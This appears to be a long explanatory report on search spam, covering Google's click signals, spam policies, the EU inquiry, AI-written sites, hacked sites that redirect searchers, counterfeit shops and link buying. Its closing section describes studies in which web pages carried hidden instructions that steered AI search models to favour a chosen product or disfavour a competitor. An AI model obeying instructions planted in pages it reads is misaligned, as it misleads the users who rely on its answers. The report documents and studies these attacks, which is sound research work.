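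Besides clicks, Google records how long a user hovers over a link, whether they return from the page and how quickly, according to a court opinion quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs*. The opinion also states that 13 months of Google's data equals more than 17 years of Bing's.

Both sides had reasons to exaggerate. The plaintiffs argued that Google's data gave it a lead that rivals couldn't close, which made clicks sound decisive. Google had reason to play clicks down, and Lehman himself said that newer machine-learning systems can work with less user data. The testimony establishes that clicks affect rankings, but not by how much.

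The leak of May 2024 calls for the same caution. Marketers published about 2,500 pages of internal Google documentation that had appeared online by mistake. The pages listed fields for good clicks, bad clicks and the last result on which a searcher stayed longest, as well as a measure of a whole site's authority. Google confirmed that the documents were genuine but warned against drawing conclusions from outdated or incomplete information. The fields show what Google stored, but not how much weight the ranking gave them or whether it used them at all. Hobo Web, an SEO consultant's site, described the trial and the leak as seeming like "a new canon of truth", which overstates what the leak shows.

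Raw clicks would also be a poor guide to quality, because the same page gets far more of them in first place than in second (43% against 24% in the Powermeter experiment). A search engine that promoted the most-clicked results would keep rewarding pages for already being on top. It can avoid this by comparing a page's click rate with the normal rate for its position, so that 35% counts in a page's favour in second place but against it in first.

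#### Fake clicks

Clicks are harder to fake than words because a convincing fake click has to look as if it came from a real person with a normal search history. Some sellers use software that imitates searchers, and others pay people to search for a phrase, click the client's page and stay there for a while. In 2014, Rand Fishkin, a well-known marketer, asked his Twitter followers to search for an obscure phrase and click on his blog. Within a few hours, the page rose from seventh place to first. This was a single trial without a control, and sudden interest in a rare phrase may have affected the ranking through something other than the clicks.

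What is publicly known about Navboost suggests that obscure queries are the easiest to manipulate. To raise a page's share of clicks by one percentage point across the whole 13 months, a manipulator would need about 3,900 fake clicks for a phrase with 30,000 searches a month, but only 13 for a phrase with 100. The rare phrase is worth much less, but a single new customer may still repay the cost for a law firm or a roofer. Search engines can respond by ignoring clicks from suspicious sources and by limiting how far any one group of clicks can move a page. The leaked documents refer to "squashed" click counts, which seems to mean a limit of this kind.

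### The helpful content system

In August 2022, Google introduced its helpful content system. Like Panda, it used machine learning to score whole sites. It looked for sites with a lot of material that seemed to exist mainly to attract search visitors. Google told owners to ask whether they were merely summarising what others had said, or writing about a subject only because it was popular. The system had to infer a writer's motive from the pages, and Google did not disclose how it did this.

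The version that Google launched in September 2023 caused the loudest complaints. HouseFresh, a small site that buys and tests air purifiers, said in 2024 that it had lost 91% of its visits from Google. Retro Dodo, a site about old video games, reported a loss of about 85%. These figures come from the sites' owners, but the falls were steep and closely followed Google's updates. AI Overviews came later, so they can't explain how the falls began.

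A fall in traffic doesn't prove that Google made a mistake, since better pages may have overtaken the old ones. But HouseFresh said that large magazines that had never tested the products now ranked above it. Google replied that it launches changes only after testing shows that they help searchers. In October 2024, it invited about 20 affected publishers to its headquarters. According to several of them, its search liaison, Danny Sullivan, said that nothing was wrong with their sites but could not promise that they would recover. If he was right, owners who had spent a year rewriting their sites to suit Google's system had been trying to fix a problem the sites didn't have.

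Google had already merged the separate system into its main ranking software in March 2024. It later said that the changes had reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 45%, but it didn't publish the data behind that number.

### A year of "best product" searches

The best independent evidence from this period comes from *Is Google Getting Worse?* by Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024). They compiled 7,392 queries of the form "best headphones" or "best anvils" from standard lists of product categories. They collected the top 20 organic results for each query from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results. They did this on 24 August 2022, and then about every two weeks from 26 October 2022 to 19 September 2023.

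This gave them 6.6 million results. For comparison, they ran the queries through ChatNoir, a research search engine that mainly matches words in a fixed collection of the 200 million most popular web pages. They also sorted the most frequent sites by hand. Some were genuine testers, magazines or shops, while others were outright spam or review farms, which produce low-effort buying guides.

| Search engine | Results with affiliate links | Review farms and spam among the most frequent sites |
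|---|---|---|
| Google (through Startpage) | 29% | 24% |
| Bing | 42% | 37% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 45% |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 13% |

Only 2.35% of all pages in the fixed collection had affiliate links. According to the paper's abstract, most search results use affiliate marketing, but the paper's figures for search results are all below half. They are still many times the rate for the web in general. The higher rate isn't surprising in itself, because someone who searches for "best headphones" wants reviews, and publishers put affiliate links in reviews.

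On average, higher-ranked pages had more affiliate links and longer, more repetitive text. This pattern was almost perfectly regular in the averages for each position but very weak for individual pages, so the number of affiliate links on a page was a poor predictor of its rank. In the sample that the researchers inspected, every page with more than 100 affiliate links was spam.

#### Short-lived gains

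Google's updates worked for a while. The first helpful content update and a product review update in September 2022 together had the largest effect, and several spam sites vanished completely. The number of affiliate links on Google's most link-heavy pages fell sharply after September and dipped again after updates in February and April 2023, but it rose gradually between updates. Bing's figure fell by almost 70% between February and August 2023, for reasons Microsoft did not explain.

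Most of the spam sites were short-lived. Many began as plausible review sites, switched to mass-produced lists of products copied from Amazon, and disappeared by the end of the study. This pattern is consistent with the earlier calculation about disposable sites. Magazines were the largest group of newcomers among the 30 most frequent sites, which lends some support to HouseFresh's complaint. Only one of the 45 sites that appeared most often in Google's results actually tested products.

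Bevendorff and colleagues concluded that search engines and spammers alternately gain an advantage over each other. By the end of the study, Google's results contained somewhat less affiliate spam than at the start, but the text in the results from all three search engines it covered had become more repetitive.

The study can't answer the question in its title. It has no data from before 2022, so it can't compare Google's results with those of earlier years. It also covers one of the most commercial kinds of search, and queries about illnesses, news or local buses might not show the same problem. It gives "best anvils" the same weight as "best headphones", although far fewer people search for anvils. It treats affiliate links and repetitive wording as signs of poor quality, and nobody checked whether the advice was accurate. Sorting the sites by hand was also difficult. The two researchers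 agreed on 76% of them and sometimes couldn't tell a magazine from a review farm.

ChatNoir is also an imperfect comparison. Spammers don't try to influence it, and it was worse at finding reviews, which made up 39% of its results and 54% of Google's. Its results probably look less spammy partly because more of them weren't reviews.

### The 2024 spam rules

Scoring whole sites made a good reputation more valuable, and people found ways to get one without earning it. In March 2024, Google banned three practices that Bevendorff and colleagues had also encountered.

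The first is the mass production of pages with little value to readers. An older rule focused on automatically generated text, but Google no longer has to prove that a machine wrote the pages.

Another rule covers expired domains. When an organisation stops paying for its web address, anyone can buy it, and the address may keep some of the ranking it earned under the old owner. One of Google's examples of breaking the rule is casino content on a former primary school's site. Bevendorff and colleagues found several spam sites at addresses that had probably been sold or hijacked.

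The third rule, on site reputation abuse, covers renting out a trusted site's standing. Google at first exempted outside content that the host supervised closely, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Updates Web Search Spam Policies* shows that Google added a definition of "close oversight or involvement". Publishers could therefore claim that they supervised a partner's shopping pages. In November 2024, Google ruled this out by saying that the host's involvement did not change the nature of outside content. Forbes then stopped using freelancers for some kinds of article and blamed Google's rule, although Google says that freelance work is not abuse in itself.

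Google has kept enforcing the rules through periodic spam updates. According to PPC Land, it had released its third of the year by August 2026, and that update added no new kinds of offence.

### The European inquiry

Google began to enforce the reputation rule in Europe in January 2025. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To German Sites* (2025) reported that in Germany, a search for discount codes had previously listed many news websites but no longer showed outside companies' pages in the top results.

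Newspapers lost income, though searchers who wanted a discount code may not have missed their pages. On 13 November 2025, the European Commission opened an inquiry into Google's anti-spam policy. JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025) says that the inquiry concerned Articles 6(5) and 6(12) of the Digital Markets Act and whether Google treated publishers in a fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory way. The Commission thought that the policy affected "a common and legitimate way" for publishers to earn money. Pandu Nayak, Google's chief scientist for search, called the inquiry "misguided", according to Youboox. Alphabet risked a fine of up to 10% of its annual worldwide turnover, according to Euronews' *Brussels to probe Google for allegedly demoting news in search results* (2025).

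Google and the publishers disagreed about who the rule punished, and each side's view fits some pages. Google saw a coupon page on a newspaper's site as an outside company using the newspaper's name. The publishers saw it as an ordinary business partnership, and objected that a dominant search company was deciding which partnerships they could have.

Google offered concessions in May 2026, when its EU competition fines since 2017 totalled €9.5 billion, according to The Next Web's *Google offers EU concessions on news-search ranking* (2026). In August, it gave up penalties in searches from the EEA, keeping only the option of ranking the offending section separately from its host. PPC Land likens a penalty to "an intervention against a ranking" and separation to the "withdrawal of a subsidy". A casino section with no merit of its own should rank about the same either way, but separation would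 be slower, since Google says only that it happens "over time". The first-place page in the earlier example earned $6,000 a month, so each month of delay would be worth that much to its owner.

Google also promised mediation to eligible sites that still dispute a penalty after asking for reconsideration. It gave site owners two days' notice of the change.

In a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune, *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026), Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier welcomed "the repeal of this policy". Google had not repealed the policy and said it remained committed to it. *Google’s Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, presents the outcome as a downside of the European law. That objection would be stronger if separation turned out to be slow or incomplete, but nobody outside Google can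 measure that yet.

The Commission had aimed to finish its probe within 12 months, according to SBC News' *Google hit with EU probe over suspected demoting of news sites* (2025). After Google's change, the Commission said it would monitor whether the new rules comply with the law. Google began emailing site owners about the change on 4 November 2026. Some emails went to sites that no longer had a penalty, as Schwartz (2026) noted in *Google Email Notifications For Site Reputation Policy Manual Actions No Longer Impact*.

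### AI-written pages in search results

Language models have greatly reduced the content farm's main expense, which was paying for articles. Demand Media paid about $15 for an article, so 290,000 of them would have cost it more than $4 million. If a model can write one for five cents, the same number costs $14,500, and an article that earns a cent per visit recovers its cost after five visits.

*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) found 18 sites that together had more than 290,000 posts and all earned advertising money through the same Google account. Each site covers one narrow subject, such as eggs, and credits every article to a single invented author with an AI-generated portrait.

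The researchers mainly wanted to measure how common such sites are. Software that detects AI-written text makes many mistakes on single pages, so they examined 15 pages from each site and classified the site using all the scores together. In tests, this method wrongly flagged only about 0.12% of human-written sites. The rate must be low for the same reason as with Panda. If 5% of sites were AI-written and a detector wrongly flagged 1% of the others, one in six flagged sites would be human-written.

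Between February and August 2025, researchers sent Bing 10,000 how-to queries taken from the titles of wikiHow articles. Of the 18,169 sites that appeared in the top 20 results and had enough text to classify, 13.6% consisted mostly of AI-written text. At least one such site appeared in the top ten for 43.8% of the queries. Bing ranked these sites only slightly lower than the others, at a median position of 12 rather than 11.

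Of the 2,470 AI-written sites, 555 used an address that had been almost empty or inactive before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. One address had belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies and now carries blog posts on subjects from weather to tattoos. This looks a lot like the abuse of expired domains that Google banned in 2024, but the searches were on Bing, so they don't show whether Google's rule works.

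The figures are minimums, because the detector misses text from the newest models. It detected the sites the researchers made with the website builder Wix in April 2025, but none of the 67 they made after Wix changed its software in September 2026. A commercial detector, Pangram, detected all 67, but using it on 100,000 sites would have cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for the detector they used.

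Other estimates vary widely, mainly because they count different things. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) corrects for detection errors and includes pages that people wrote and software edited. *SlopShape* (2026) quotes estimates from two marketing firms, Graphite and Ahrefs, for newly published material. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Allaham and Diakopoulos looked at the sources that AI search engines cite.

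| What the researchers counted | AI-written share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Sites in Bing's how-to results, 2025 | at least 13.6% | He and Govindan |
| Sources cited by AI search engines | about 16% | *Synthetic Sources?* |
| Sites archived between January and July 2026 | at least 20.9% | He and Govindan |
| Crawlable pages with AI-generated or AI-edited text, August 2026 | about 24% | *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* |
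| New English articles written mainly by AI | about half | Graphite, in *SlopShape* |
| New pages with any AI involvement | about three quarters | Ahrefs, in *SlopShape* |

An AI-written page isn't necessarily spam. Many of the sites in the archived sample belong to plumbers, clinics and other businesses that probably used a language model because they had no writer. Among the how-to results, AI-written sites were about as likely as other sites to have an obvious way of making money. He and Govindan measured how often searchers meet AI-written pages, but did not check whether the pages gave good instructions.

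## Who profits from search spam, and what has reduced it?

Some sellers can't buy search advertisements, so organic results are their obvious alternative. Unlicensed pharmacies are one example. Google paid $500 million in 2011 to settle a US Department of Justice case about accepting their advertisements, and it now tries to keep them out, according to *A Nearly Four-Year Longitudinal Study of Search-Engine Poisoning* (Leontiadis, Moore and Christin, 2014). Security researchers have studied such sellers by posing as customers, infiltrating their networks and reading their order numbers, so the sellers' income is easier to estimate than that of most people who manipulate rankings.

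### Hacked websites that lead to pharmacies

For *Measuring and Analyzing Search-Redirection Attacks in the Illicit Online Prescription Drug Trade*, Leontiadis, Moore and Christin (2011) sent Google 218 drug-related queries a day for about nine months between April 2010 and February 2011, and followed the first 64 results for each query. About one in three results was a hacked website that redirected searchers to an online pharmacy.

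The attacker breaks into an established site, such as a university's or a charity's, often through outdated blogging software, and plants code that cloaks it. The code shows Google's crawler drug names and links to other hacked sites. People who click on the site after a drug search are sent to a pharmacy, usually through an intermediate site called a traffic broker, so the pharmacy benefits from the hacked site's ranking. Anyone who types the address directly sees the normal page, so the owner rarely notices.

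The median hacked site kept redirecting searchers for 47 days, and 16% did so throughout the first six months. Sites with a high PageRank lasted longer than sites with none (153 days against 17), partly because they are less likely to drop out of the results. University sites made up 6% of the hacked sites but 35% of the attack's visibility, a measure that gives more weight to results near the top. Only nine of the 23,042 sites in the results were licensed pharmacies. The later study found that redirecting sites also dominated the results for harmless queries, such as those about a drug's side effects, so not all the searchers were looking for illegal sellers.

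Leontiadis and colleagues also estimated how often these visits ended in a sale. A Google planning tool suggested that people made about 35 million searches a month for the drug terms they had collected. Since 38% of results led to hacked sites, they assumed that these sites received about 13 million visits a month from Google, and they added 7 million from other search engines. They then put drugs in the shopping baskets of 150 pharmacies. Of these, 94 used one of just 21 payment sites, which together had about 855,000 visits a month. About three quarters of the sites linking to the payment sites were pharmacies, so

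sales per visit ≈ (0.75 × 855,000) ÷ 20,000,000 ≈ 3.2%

If only one in ten visitors to a payment site paid, the rate would be about 0.3%. The two rates imply between 64,000 and 640,000 sales a month. The researchers call their estimate a lower bound, which seems too confident, because some customers must have reached the payment sites through email spam. But email probably accounted for few of the sales. An earlier estimate put sales from Storm, a network of hacked computers that sent at least a fifth of the world's spam at its peak, at about 2,100 a month. At that rate, all email spam would have produced roughly 10,500 sales a month, or a sixth of the lowest figure for search.

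The people who hack the sites are often not the people who sell the drugs. Many sellers run affiliate programmes, which pay independent advertisers a commission on each sale. *Knock It Off* (Der, Saul and colleagues, 2014) describes how these programmes handle the shops, card payments, customer support and delivery, while the advertisers only have to find customers. The study, which is about email spam, reports that the prominent programmes take in millions of dollars a month.

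### A small botnet

A botnet is a group of hacked machines under one operator's control. Wang, Savage and Voelker, in *Juice* (2013), studied a botnet of hacked websites used to push one another up Google's results. They contacted about 40 owners of hacked sites before one sent them the code the hackers had planted. They used it to pose as members of the botnet and download its target search terms and links to other members, and tracked the botnet this way from October 2011 to June 2012.

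The botnet was small, with 695 active sites on average and never more than 939, whereas email botnets use tens or hundreds of thousands of computers. It could still raise pages in the results for thousands of search terms within 24 hours. Between April and June 2011, it seems to have been the main source of manipulated results for trending searches on Google. Trending subjects are probably easier to exploit because few established pages cover them yet.

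Almost nobody was trying to stop the botnet. More than half of the sites that left it had been in it for over two months, and 549 other sites were still active when the study ended. The researchers warned nearly 70 owners, but only seven removed the code. The operator could therefore be careless. A month after one update, a third of the sites still ran an old version of the software, and the botnet kept linking to sites that had left it.

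One search spam operator at first earned most of its money from fake antivirus software, which warns people about invented infections and charges to remove them. After that market suffered a large setback, the operator tried paid clicks, malware and searches for cheap software, but never returned to its earlier level of activity. This is only one case, but it suggests that losing a well-paying customer can reduce spam even when the spammer can still manipulate rankings.

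Other operators use more sites and get few visitors from each. *deSEO* (John, Yu and colleagues, 2011) describes an attack that spread malware through more than 5,000 domains and drew over 81,000 visits, or about 16 per domain. That would be a poor return on a purchased site, but hacked sites cost attackers very little.

### The price of a link

Publishers with a legitimate business are more likely to buy links than to hack websites. One source of links is a private blog network, a group of sites that look independent but belong to one operator, who uses them to sell or supply links. In *Purchased Fame* (2019), Van Goethem, Miramirkhani and colleagues found that links from these networks were highly effective at promoting a site in several of the cases they measured. They also trained software to recognise the networks from their text and links. It was 98.7% accurate in tests, and it found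 thousands of network sites among more than 50,000 websites. At that accuracy, it would have misclassified roughly 650 of the 50,000.

Link prices depend heavily on the linking site's reputation. When the marketing firm Ahrefs asked site owners for quotes in 2018, a link in an existing article averaged about $360. The $3,000 in the earlier example would buy eight of these. If they moved the page from second place to first, the publisher that sells accident victims' details would recover the cost in four days. The publisher that earns a cent per visit would need five years, so it has little reason to buy links at this price.

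### What the spam sold

The studies above can't show which trades use search spam most, because the researchers chose the searches, and a study of drug queries will naturally find pharmacies. The best comparison is in *GEOHUNTER* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which summarises earlier measurements of Chinese search spam. Ordinary commerce made up at most a fifth of what that spam promoted, and most of the rest was gambling, counterfeit goods and unlicensed pharmacies. Tang and colleagues also studied a network that writes articles for AI assistants to cite, and found that 96% of its promotion for lesser-known clients was for ordinary goods and services.

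Illegal sellers have strong reasons to use search spam, but they are also easier to find with the research methods used, because redirects and cloaking leave clear evidence. Ten links bought by a plumber look much like ten genuine recommendations, so ordinary firms probably account for more manipulation than these figures suggest.

The illegal trades also seem fairly separate. Leontiadis and colleagues (2014) compared the sites that promoted drugs with those that promoted watches, software, gambling and books, and only 0.9% of the hacked sites served both groups. Shutting down one trade's network would therefore do little to the others.

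### Demotion, warning labels and seizures

The best evidence on what reduces search spam comes from counterfeit fashion, because its sellers accidentally revealed their sales. For *Search + Seizure* (2014), Wang, Der and colleagues ran 1,600 Google searches a day for fashion brands and other products from November 2013 to July 2014, and checked the top 100 results. They found 2.7 million manipulated results, which led through about 27,000 hacked or purpose-built sites to 7,484 shops. They used software to trace more than half of these results to 52 campaigns. In the five worst-affected categories, between 31% and 42% of the top 100 results were manipulated at some point.

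The profit margins explain the effort. A fake of a $2,400 handbag sold for $250 and cost as little as $20 to make. One supplier's tracking page showed about 256,000 deliveries in nine months. A fake Chanel shop had left its visitor statistics public, and they showed 93,509 visits in July and August 2014. The researchers estimated that it got about one order per 151 visits. If each order earned $230, as the handbag would, the shop made about $1.50 per visit, or roughly $142,000 in two months, before paying for promotion, shipping and card fees.

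Even that is probably too high, because the researchers' count may include customers who left without paying. The shops numbered orders in sequence and issued each number before taking payment. The researchers started an order, noted its number, abandoned it and started another a week later. If the number had risen from 500 to 570, other customers had started up to 69 orders in between. The researchers did this 1,408 times at 290 shops and compared the changes in order numbers with Google's actions and the brands' lawsuits.

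**Demotion** appeared to work when it was thorough. In mid-December 2013, the campaign with the most hacked and purpose-built sites lost most of its places in the top 100, and Google labelled half of the remaining results as hacked. Its shops soon received fewer orders and later stopped processing them, but the researchers couldn't tell whether Google had caused the fall or the operator had given up. Another campaign had almost no results in the top ten for most of March 2014 but still had hundreds in the top 100, and its orders held steady. Moving spam off the first page may not be enough, or customers may have been using searches the study didn't track. In the Chanel case, the researchers' searches found fewer than half of the sites sending visitors to the shop.

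**Warning labels** from Google, which read "This site may be hacked", appeared below only 2.5% of the manipulated results. Google usually labelled only a site's home page, while the manipulated pages were often deeper in the site. Labelling every manipulated page on the sites it had already identified would have raised the share to just 3.7%. When the researchers could time a label, it appeared between 13 and 32 days on average after they first saw the manipulated page. Searchers could also click past the label, unlike Google's malware warning, which blocks the way to the site.

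**Domain seizures** let a brand take over a shop's web address through a court order. Two firms acting for brands seized almost 40,000 addresses in about two years, but the researchers saw seizures at only 290 of the 7,484 shops they studied, or 3.9%. On average, a shop had been in the search results for 48 to 68 days before it lost its address. Seizures reduced sales while they lasted. When a brand seized the address of a British shop selling fake Abercrombie clothes in February 2014, orders fell immediately. Within 24 hours, the campaign behind the shop was sending visitors to a new address, and its other shops weren't affected.

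Campaigns opened replacements for 187 of the 290 seized shops, an average of 7 days after one firm's seizures and 15 days after the other's. A new address costs a few dollars, and seizing one costs 50 to 100 times as much. More importantly, seizing a shop leaves the campaign's valuable asset, its high-ranking pages, in place. Brands hesitate to seize the addresses of those pages because many belong to innocent owners of hacked sites.

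Wang, Der and colleagues found that sales followed visibility in the search results, so removing a whole campaign from the results should work better than removing its shops one at a time. They did not calculate how many orders each measure prevented.

### How pharmacy spammers adapted

Leontiadis and colleagues (2014) followed the drug searches until September 2013, long enough to compare the results before and after several changes by Google and browser makers.

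| Change | Share of drug results that redirected to other sites |
|---|---|
| Google's Panda update, February 2011 | Fell by 2.3 percentage points, then rose by 15.5 between April and June |
| Google gradually stopped telling sites what visitors had searched for, October 2011 to March 2012 | Rose by 9.9 points |
| Firefox, Safari and Chrome made encrypted search the default, July 2012 to January 2013 | Levelled off, then fell by about 20 points |

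The second and third changes mattered because many hacked sites used a visitor's search terms to decide whether to redirect them. Google announced its change well in advance to help honest sites, which also gave spammers time to prepare. The browser changes may have worked better because they affected most searchers within six months. Redirecting sites grew from about 30% of results in late 2010 to a peak of nearly 60% in late 2012. The researchers don't claim that the browser changes caused the later fall, and direct links to unlicensed pharmacies became more common as redirects declined.

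Cleaning up hacked sites had a similarly mixed effect. The median clean-up time fell from about 30 days in 2010 to about 15 in 2013, but attackers made up for this by hacking more sites, and the number of hacked sites per 100 results rose from about one to nearly four by late 2012.

Traffic brokers looked like a better target than the hacked sites because they lasted longer, a median of 86 days compared with 34 (excluding sites seen for only one day). Seven networks hosted most of the brokers. One, a large American cloud company, seems to have removed its brokers in 2013, and some then moved to a network in the Netherlands. Leontiadis and colleagues concluded that hosting companies would have to act together while search engines remove the results.

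### Cutting off payments

A seller can replace a web address in a day, but finding a bank that will process card payments for counterfeit goods takes longer. Wang, Der and colleagues bought goods from 16 shops, and three banks, two in China and one in South Korea, handled all the payments. They suggested targeting the banks but didn't test this approach.

McCoy and colleagues studied this approach in *Priceless* (2012), which followed the banks used by unlicensed pharmacies and pirated software sellers for two years while brand owners complained to the card networks. Persistent complaints led banks to close sellers' accounts, and some programmes struggled to keep accepting cards. Similarly, the search botnet declined after it lost its income from fake antivirus software. Neither case was a controlled experiment, and a programme that takes millions of dollars a month can afford to look for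 another bank. But the evidence favours cutting off payments over seizing addresses, because a programme relies on few banks and each is hard to replace.

This approach works only against spammers who take card payments. Sites funded by advertising are similarly vulnerable through their advertising accounts. For example, Google could close the one account behind the 18 AI-written sites that He and Govindan describe, without judging the sites' posts one by one.

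### When a known brand cheats

BMW's German site used doorway pages full of phrases such as "used cars". Google removed the site from its search results in February 2006, BMW took the pages down, and Google restored the site within days.

In February 2011, *The New York Times* reported that JCPenney had for months ranked at or near the top for many popular searches, helped by thousands of links on unrelated websites. After Google penalised the retailer, its average position for 59 searches fell from 1.3 at the start of the month to 52 on 10 February. Its rankings recovered after about three months.

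Google had a practical reason to restore both companies. People who search for BMW expect to find its website and would think less of Google if it were missing, but hardly anyone would complain about a missing shop that sells fake handbags. A well-known brand can therefore expect any penalty to be temporary, and in the meantime some customers will still reach it by typing in its address.

A temporary penalty works like a fine. If Google takes long enough to notice the manipulation, the brand may still gain more than it loses, though bad publicity adds to the loss. A longer penalty would deter more, but it would also make search results worse for people looking for that brand. The cases suggest that the main deterrent for big companies is a high chance of being caught, but JCPenney's links had worked for months before a newspaper exposed them.

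### Can a demoted site sue?

In the United States, a site that Google demotes has little legal recourse. Search King, an Oklahoma company, sold advertising links on other companies' websites and based its prices partly on their PageRank. Google lowered Search King's own PageRank in 2002, and the company sued Google for interference with its business. A federal court dismissed the case in 2003. It accepted that Google had lowered the score deliberately, but held that the First Amendment protected PageRank as an opinion about a site's importance, which could not be proved true or false. A federal court in Florida also accepted a free-speech defence in 2017, when it ruled for Google against e-ventures Worldwide, a publisher of SEO material whose sites Google had removed as spam.

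## How can a web page change an answer written by a language model?

A spammer who targets an ordinary search engine succeeds when a person clicks on the result. In AI search, the person may read only the answer, so the publisher wants the language model to cite the page, repeat its claims or recommend its product. The page must first get past several pieces of software that respond to different things.

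### The steps of AI search

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) examined ten AI search systems in *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*. Five were commercial, including ChatGPT and Perplexity. The other five were open-source, so the researchers could run them on their own machines and read the logs. The systems differ in detail but mostly follow the same sequence of steps. Suppose someone asks which water filter to buy for a small rented flat.

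The language model first decides whether to search. If it is already confident of the answer, it may reply from memory, and then no page published since its training can affect what it writes.

If it does search, it usually rewrites the question as search queries, such as "best compact water filter" and "water filter without plumbing". At least eight of the ten systems do this. Website owners can't see these queries, but they can guess them and put the likely words on their pages.

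The next step is retrieval, in which the system sends the queries to a search engine such as Google, or to its own index, and gets back a list of candidate pages. Links, titles and matching words help determine which pages are included, so both ordinary SEO and spam can work at this step. Some systems search only selected sites, which protects them from unknown spammers but not from anyone who can post on those sites.

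The system then reranks the candidates, scoring them again for relevance and keeping the best few. It often scores single passages, so a paragraph that answers the question directly can beat a longer page that takes longer to answer it. Chen and colleagues studied pages that appeared in both Google's and the AI systems' results. The pages the AI systems moved up had text broken into about 19% more pieces, and 19% more images and other media, than the pages they moved down. This is only a correlation, and good pages may simply have more of both.

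Finally, the model reads the remaining pages and writes the answer. The text of each page is part of the model's input, along with the question, so the page's style, claims and any instructions it contains can all affect the answer.

A page has to pass every step, so the chances multiply:

chance of a citation = chance that the system searches × chance that it retrieves the page × chance that the answer cites a retrieved page

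Even the most persuasive page achieves nothing if retrieval misses it.

### Spam that worked on Google

To test whether existing spam gets through these steps, Chen and colleagues sent Google 11,800 queries, about a fifth of them for illegal goods or services and the rest trending searches. They used software to look for spam in the top 50 results for each query. They then chose 1,000 sites, 200 for each of five techniques: keyword stuffing, link farms, cloaking, redirects, and hiding an illicit promotion inside text copied from a legitimate page. For each site, they ran the query that had found it three times on each of nine AI search systems. They left out Google's AI Overviews because these appeared too unpredictably.

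On average, the systems did not search at all for 15.7% of the queries. When they did search, retrieval missed the spam site 98.2% of the time. When retrieval found it, the answer left it out 85.2% of the time. The chance that an answer cited the spam site was therefore

0.843 × 0.018 × 0.148 ≈ 0.0022

or about one in 450. The researchers conclude that AI search resists 99.78% of traditional black-hat SEO.

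Multiplying averages from nine different systems can mislead, but it makes little difference here, since calculating the chance for each system and then averaging gives 99.7%. The systems differed widely, though. The paper's rates imply that Komo, a small commercial service, cited about 16 of the 1,000 sites, Perplexity about six, and ChatGPT and four others none.

The bigger problem is that attacks counted as blocked even when the system had not searched or had invented its sources. ChatGPT did not search for 75.8% of the queries, and in about seven out of ten of those cases it had mistaken the query for a statement. It would have missed good pages too. A system that makes up its sources will also rarely cite a spam site. Khoj and Perplexica, two open-source systems that never cited the spam, gave unreliable links more than 60% of the time because the models had invented web addresses.

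Retrieval blocked most of the spam, but the way the researchers chose the sites made a high blocking rate at that stage very likely. Every site already ranked in Google's top 50, but several of the AI systems use other search engines, which the spammers may never have targeted. A site that ranked well on those engines and badly on Google could not have entered the sample. A site in 45th place on Google also counted as successful spam, although few searchers would ever see it. If the spam was spread evenly over the 50 places, a person who read only the first ten results would have avoided 80% of it.

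Query rewriting also seems to have stopped much spam. When the researchers sent the rewritten queries to Google, 98% failed to bring up the original site. Even queries with almost unchanged wording brought it up less than 10% of the time. The sites may have ranked only for one exact phrase, or Google may have removed many of them in the meantime. Sending the original queries again would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

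The study also has smaller problems. When checked by hand, about one in nine of the sites that the software had labelled as a given type of spam were not that type. The ChatGPT and Gemini models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5, were well out of date when the study appeared in March 2026.

The study is good evidence that spam made for Google rarely reaches AI answers by accident, but much weaker evidence that language models recognise spam, because Perplexity and Komo cited about a third of the spam sites they retrieved. A spammer who wanted to appear in AI answers would also change tactics.

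#### Pages designed for AI search

In a second experiment, the same researchers built 450 blog sites under a domain they controlled, each promoting a different invented brand of the same kind of product. Fifty sites were plain, and fifty used the best of the old spam techniques. The other 350 each used one of seven methods aimed at a particular step of AI search, such as including predicted queries, adding images or arranging the text as questions and answers. They asked each system to recommend products from these sites only, and counted how often it chose each kind of site.

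If the method made no difference, each of the nine kinds of site would get about 11% of the successes. In Perplexity's retrieval, plain sites got 7%, sites with predicted queries 20% and sites with shorter paragraphs 28%. Sites with shorter paragraphs got at least twice the plain sites' share in five of the seven systems that gave results, and sites with predicted queries did so in four. Perplexica, however, chose plain sites (20%) more often than sites with predicted queries (8%).

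Chen and colleagues report that the two methods double the manipulation rate. That rate is a share of the places in a contest between their own test sites, with no genuine pages competing, so the result does not mean that the one-in-450 rate for ordinary spam would rise to one in 225. The experiment leaves out the best-known products, ChatGPT and Gemini, because they would not open the test sites. It also leaves out Google's search, so it can't test Google's claim that small chunks of text don't help there.

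### Instructions, persuasion and false claims

The most successful "attack" in that experiment was to write shorter paragraphs, which many honest editors would recommend. A page can influence a model in three different ways, by giving it instructions, presenting information more persuasively, or stating something false.

Giving the model instructions through a page is called prompt injection. It works when the model treats text in the page as a command instead of content. Much of the early research on manipulating AI search was about this, and *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) reviews three studies from 2024. Kumar and Lakkaraju invented ten coffee machines and used software to find a string of text that made a model name a chosen machine first. Pfrommer and colleagues generated adversarial instructions and tested them on about 1,000 products in five categories. The instructions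 also worked on models whose inner workings the researchers could not see. Nestaas and colleagues put handwritten instructions on pages about invented cameras, books and news, and showed that the instructions could make a model disfavour a competitor's page. They called this a preference manipulation attack, and found that publishers who can use such attacks face a prisoner's dilemma like the one in the two-site game.

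These experiments proved that the attacks were possible, but most were too small to show how often they would work on the real web.

Research on persuasion began slightly earlier. In 2023, Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term generative engine optimisation. They rewrote web pages without adding instructions for the model, making some versions more authoritative in tone, simplifying others, or adding statistics, quotations and references. They tested the changes on 1,000 queries, with five websites for each, and measured how many words of the answer were about the rewritten page.

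Prompt injection is the easiest of the three to recognise. An instruction addressed to a language model is of no use to people reading a page about cameras, and its author often hides it. Persuasive wording is harder to recognise as manipulation. A shop that puts its test results in the first paragraph may want to sway a model, help its customers or both, and the paragraph reads the same in each case. Words such as "trusted" and "leading" are not a clear sign either, since advertisers used them long before AI search existed.

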